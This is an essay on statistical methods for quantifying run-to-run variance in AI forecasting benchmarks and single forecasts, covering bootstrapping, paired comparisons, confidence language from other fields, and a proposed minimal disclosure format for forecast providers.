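Run-to-run variance affects both published benchmark scores, such as the 0.1125 that Alur and colleagues' supervisor reached on 498 questions, and single published forecasts, such as FutureSearch's 7% for halving the rate of colds. Readers of a benchmark score need to know whether new questions and new runs would give about the same figure. With a single forecast, they mainly want to know how likely the event is, and repeated runs give only indirect evidence of that.

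### Error margins for a benchmark score

Researchers often use bootstrapping to put an interval around a benchmark score. They draw a new set of questions from the original set, allowing repeats, and compute the score. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Alur and colleagues object that this method accounts only for the choice of questions and "dramatically understates" how variable language models' forecasts are.

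The objection is too broad. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the score on question *i* into two parts, *s<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*. Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the average score the system would get on that question over unlimited runs, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the luck of the run that the researchers scored. With *n* questions and one run of each,

standard error of the average score = √[ (variance of *x* + average variance of *ε*) / *n* ]

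Resampling the questions captures both the variation from the choice of questions and the random variation between runs, because the scores already include the latter. This assumes that the random variation on one question is unrelated to that on the others.

The table applies this to an invented benchmark of 500 questions. The questions' long-run Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and single-run scores vary around them with a standard deviation of 0.08.

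| Method | Standard error it gives | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| One run, resampling questions | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| Three runs, resampling questions with all their runs | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |
| Three runs, treating all 1,500 scores as independent | 0.0044 | 0.0070 |
| Three runs, using only the variation between their overall scores | 0.0021 | 0.0070 |

The last method ignores the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticizes the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench for computing its confidence intervals this way. Such intervals are useful only to someone who cares about the benchmark's exact questions.

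Alur and colleagues also say their significance tests leave out uncertainty in the model's output. By Miller's formula, the tests include that uncertainty, because the resampled scores came from actual runs of the model.

Resampling questions misses run variance when one chance event affects many questions at once. For example, the search engine may work badly on the day of the test, or the provider may switch model versions. Suppose such effects shift the invented benchmark's overall score with a standard deviation of 0.005. The correct standard error for one run is then 0.0091, but resampling still gives 0.0076. Researchers can detect these effects only by repeating the whole benchmark, preferably on different days.

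### Resampling questions and runs together

If a system has run several times on each question, the researchers can resample as follows:

1. Draw questions with replacement. If several questions depend on the same event, draw them as a group.
2. For each drawn question, keep all its runs, or draw the same number of runs from them with replacement.
3. Average the scores, and repeat the procedure several thousand times.

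*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) discusses both versions of step 2 for data in which each person wrote several texts. It calls the first a clustered bootstrap and the second, which is more conservative, a hierarchical bootstrap. The choice hardly matters for the invented benchmark with three runs, where the second gives a standard error of 0.0072 instead of 0.0070.

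The order of the draws matters more. *GraSP* (2026), a study of how agents combine skills, draws three runs first and then draws tasks separately within each run. Variation from the choice of tasks then partly averages out across the runs, although all the runs actually faced the same tasks. On the invented benchmark, this order would give a standard error of 0.0047, which is about a third too small.

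A system that publishes the average of ten runs has only one score per question, so resampling the questions is enough. Also resampling the ten runs would make the system look slightly worse than it is, because ten runs drawn with replacement usually contain fewer than ten different forecasts.

Grouping related questions can change the interval far more than these choices do. The 1,610 questions in Alur and colleagues' set come from only 322 prediction markets, each with five forecast dates. The five questions from one market have the same outcome, so their scores are likely to be similar. If scores within a market have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is 1.7 times the one from resampling single questions. The system scored worse than the market price on this set, with a p-value of 0.057, and resampling whole markets would probably have weakened that evidence. Miller found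 that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. He recommends publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions.

### Comparing systems on the same questions

A comparison of two systems is much more precise if both answer the same questions. Murphy's breakdown of scores gives an idea of the gain. Suppose that, leaving aside the choice of system, differences between questions contribute 62 units to the variance of a single run's score and everything else contributes 35. If the two systems answer different questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 × (62 + 35) = 194 per question. If they answer the same questions, the variance from the questions cancels out, leaving 2 × 35 = 70. Each system must therefore answer about 2.8 times as many questions to reach the same precision when the questions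 differ. This assumes that a hard question lowers both systems' scores by the same amount.

Pairing also prevents unfair comparisons. Murphy's forecaster had a Brier Index of 73.3 on two rounds of ForecastBench questions, while Grok 4.20 had 70.5. But Grok had entered only the first round, which was the harder of the two for Murphy's forecaster. On the questions that both answered, the gap was 1.4 points instead of 2.8 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

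Pairing and repeated runs help more together than either does alone. In Wang's example, two models must typically differ by 11 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the problems or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers. Probabilities usually vary less between runs than right-or-wrong scores do, so extra runs may help forecasting comparisons less.

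If each system is run only once, luck can decide a close ranking. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six coding agents, whose scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), with 30 runs per system, the best reasoning strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of comparisons between single runs.

Lowering the temperature to zero is a poor way to reduce the variance of a model's scores. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of its scores is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from random variation between runs on the same question. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, which removes the variation between runs. But the total variance stays at 1/4, and all of it is now variance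 between questions, which averaging over runs cannot reduce.

Even well-designed comparisons need many questions when the systems perform similarly. According to simulations in *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the market from a forecaster slightly better or worse than it.

More questions from the same few months may not help, because one event can affect many of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Suppose each event has a 90% chance if one candidate wins the presidential election and a 10% chance if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. A forecaster who treats the first candidate's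 victory as certain says 90%, which gives an expected score of 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not. The second forecaster does worse on average but has an even chance of topping the benchmark by a wide margin. If the first candidate wins, resampling hundreds of these questions would put a narrow interval around the 0.09, which would leave out the uncertainty about the election.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different forecast dates. They also advise researchers to publish at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, to measure any advantage over human crowds, and to break results down by topic and by how far in advance each forecast was made.

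### What forecast providers disclose

Benchmark organizers now publish a good deal about uncertainty. In its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus gives an interval and a p-value (0.247) for the professionals' lead over the ten best bots, and notes that the lead is small compared with the variation between questions. Metaculus also states that 173 bots took part and 297 questions counted. The Forecasting Research Institute gives p-values for its comparisons with superforecasters. In 2025, Alur and colleagues could not compare their forecasts question by question with those in the original ForecastBench paper, because the paper's individual model forecasts were not public. By 2026, Murphy could make this kind of comparison with several systems on the leaderboard.

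Customers seem to get less information about a single forecast. FutureSearch gave Alexander one probability, four reasons, a list of sources and a suggested follow-up question about a smaller reduction in colds. He doesn't report the number of runs, the spread or the model version for either FutureSearch or its rival Preseen. He also asked a human superforecaster, who gave a range of 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. A spread from repeated runs would not by itself provide that kind of explanation.

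Researchers describe their systems in more detail, as the table shows.

| Forecast | Runs | How they are combined | Model details |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, in Alexander's account | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Alur and colleagues | 10 | Mean, possible revision by the supervisor, √3 correction | OpenAI o3 unless stated otherwise |
| Murphy, ForecastBench comparison | 5 | Average of log-odds, then a correction fitted to outcomes | Gemini 3.1 Pro at its "high" thinking level, with Brave search |
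| Fezzi | 1, plus 5 more on 150 trials | Not combined | Version that answered, settings and dates of the calls |

Mantic's researchers likewise stated the number of runs in their study of model combinations. But a customer cannot tell from a company's research settings how many runs went into a particular forecast.

How the forecasts are combined can change the published number considerably. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots average several forecasts, adjust the result for calibration, and limit how close it can get to 0 or 1. The final probability may therefore differ from the result of every individual run.

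### Likelihood and confidence in other fields

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have rules for stating how likely something is separately from how well founded the judgment is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, issued its current guidance to authors in 2010. The guidance gives numerical ranges for likelihood terms, such as 66% to 100% for "likely". Authors rate confidence separately on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how strong and consistent the evidence is and how much the studies, models and experts agree.

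American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version also has a table of likelihood terms, but it defines them differently from the IPCC. A 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" for the IPCC, so AI forecasters have good reason to keep publishing numbers.

The two sets of rules also differ on whether likelihood and confidence may appear in the same sentence. A 2013 IPCC summary stated with "medium confidence" that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. ICD 203 forbids such sentences, to keep readers from confusing the two ideas.

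A narrow spread between runs is not the same as either kind of confidence. Agreement in the IPCC's sense is more convincing when it comes from separate lines of evidence, such as tree rings and ice cores. Five runs of one model, all given the same news article, amount to little more than one line of evidence. A provider that reported a small spread as "high confidence" would be claiming something it had not checked.

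In 2011, American officials' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser discuss this case in a 2015 article. They argue that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into one number without losing anything that matters for an immediate decision. This fits the earlier result that the expected payoff of a single bet depends only on the mean. In their view, a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far the estimate might move if new information arrives.

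A 2018 paper divides confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. In one experiment, each part had its own effect on how national security professionals judged proposed actions. In another, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty could consistently distinguish the three parts when making political forecasts.

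The spread of repeated runs looks most like the second part, the range of reasonable opinion, but it covers only the opinions that one program produces. Responsiveness may be more useful to a customer who can wait before acting. Suppose a system gives a bill a 30% chance of becoming law, and a committee will vote on it next month. The system could also report an expected forecast of 70% if the committee approves the bill and 10% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent only if the probability of approval is one in three, because 0.70 × 1/3 + 0.10 × 2/3 = 0.30. They would show the customer that waiting a month is worthwhile, which a standard deviation of 5 points would not.

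### Whether to show the spread

Publishing the spread would show customers whether a program's runs for a 30% forecast ranged from 28% to 32% or from 5% to 70%. It would also show whether a change from 30% last week to 36% today is within the program's usual variation.

The main objection is that readers may take a narrow range to mean that the event's probability is known precisely. Three studies reported by Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory in 2015 give this concern some support. The studies covered numerical ranges, including ranges around probabilities, and readers differed widely in how they thought the possible values were distributed within them. People who were better with numbers were more likely to imagine a bell-shaped curve, and adding a best estimate made that reading more common. Someone who sees "30%, range 22% to 38%" may therefore picture a bell curve for the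 true chance of the event, although repeated runs do not measure how likely each value is to be the true chance.

A second concern is that showing any uncertainty makes readers distrust the source, but this seems less serious. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested it in 2020 with figures such as unemployment, partly on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but numerical ranges reduced their trust only slightly. But these figures described the present. No published experiment appears to have tested how people interpret the spread of an AI system's repeated forecasts.

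Providers might also compete to report the narrowest spread. A provider could reduce its spread to zero by storing its first answer to each question and returning it every time. Steadier forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, so this competition could mislead customers even if every published figure were correct.

On balance, it seems better to publish the spread, but in a sentence that explains what it measures, because a "± 5" next to the probability is easy to misread. A provider with room for only one number should give the mean.

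### A minimal report

Suppose a system runs ten times on the question about the bill and returns 22%, 25%, 27%, 28%, 30%, 30%, 32%, 33%, 35% and 38%. A short report, with all details invented, could read as follows:

> **The bill has a 30% chance of becoming law by June 30, 2027.** This is the plain average of ten runs made on December 4, 2026, with no later adjustment. All ten used the same model version (Model X, September 2026), prompt and search tool, and each searched separately. No run failed. Single runs differed by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which measures how repeatable the program is, not how close 30% is to the right probability. Without access to market prices, the same version has forecast 400 other questions that have since resolved. Its Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.17 for always giving the base rate. Of 60 events that it gave a probability between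 25% and 35%, 20 happened. We don't know whether a wider spread goes with larger errors for this system.

The mean comes first because it is the forecast. The rule used to compute it matters because other rules would give different numbers. For example, Alur and colleagues' √3 correction would turn 30% into 19%. Failed runs also change the forecast. In the earlier case of four runs at 95% and a timed-out run counted as 50%, a plain average gives 86%, while Murphy's average of the log-odds gives 91%.

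Readers can use the number of runs to judge how stable the average is and how far to trust the spread itself. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points before rounding, an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a second set of ten would usually give an average within about 4 points of the first.

Readers need to know what varied because the same 5 points could come from separate searches, as here, or from different wordings or models.

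The model version and date help readers judge whether a later change in the forecast reflects news or a new model. The version reported should be the one that actually answered, as in Fezzi's records.

The calibration record is the only item that compares the system's probabilities with actual outcomes. In the example, 20 of 60 events (33%) happened, which is close to the forecast 30%. But a sample of 60 is consistent with a true frequency anywhere from about 22% to 46%, so the provider should publish the counts along with the percentage.

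A report of calibration also needs a measure of accuracy, as an example from Paleka and colleagues shows. If 100 cardinals could become pope, a forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favorites won instead of one in ten, but is more useful. The second forecaster also has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

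The record should state whether the system saw market prices. On 76 questions from prediction markets, access to the price improved the Brier score of Alur and colleagues' system from 0.085 to 0.075, so a record built with prices may not apply to a question that has no market. Market prices are also hard to improve on. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. *The Copier Line* also warns against comparing the benchmark's published index across dates. The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their underlying score had not changed, because the benchmark rescales all results against a reference, and that reference had moved.

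The last sentence of the example is an instruction not to treat the spread as a warning of error. A provider could replace it with a finding from the test that compares forecasts with equal means, but 400 questions are too few to detect a moderate effect. Evidence from another company's system would not be enough, because the spread depends so much on the forecasting program.

A summary of the reasons is also worth adding where there is space. The format Cao and colleagues use is a good example because a reader who disagrees with one of the multipliers can recalculate the forecast.

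The same ten runs could also produce this version:

> The bill has a 30% chance of becoming law (95% confidence interval: 27% to 33%).

The interval is calculated correctly, as the mean plus or minus about two standard errors. It estimates the average that the program would give over unlimited runs, but most readers would conclude that the bill's chance of passing almost certainly lies between 27% and 33%. With 1,000 equally scattered runs, the interval would shrink to between 29.7% and 30.3%, although nobody would have learned anything more about the bill. If the estimates don't account for the president's promised veto, all 1,000 could be far too high.
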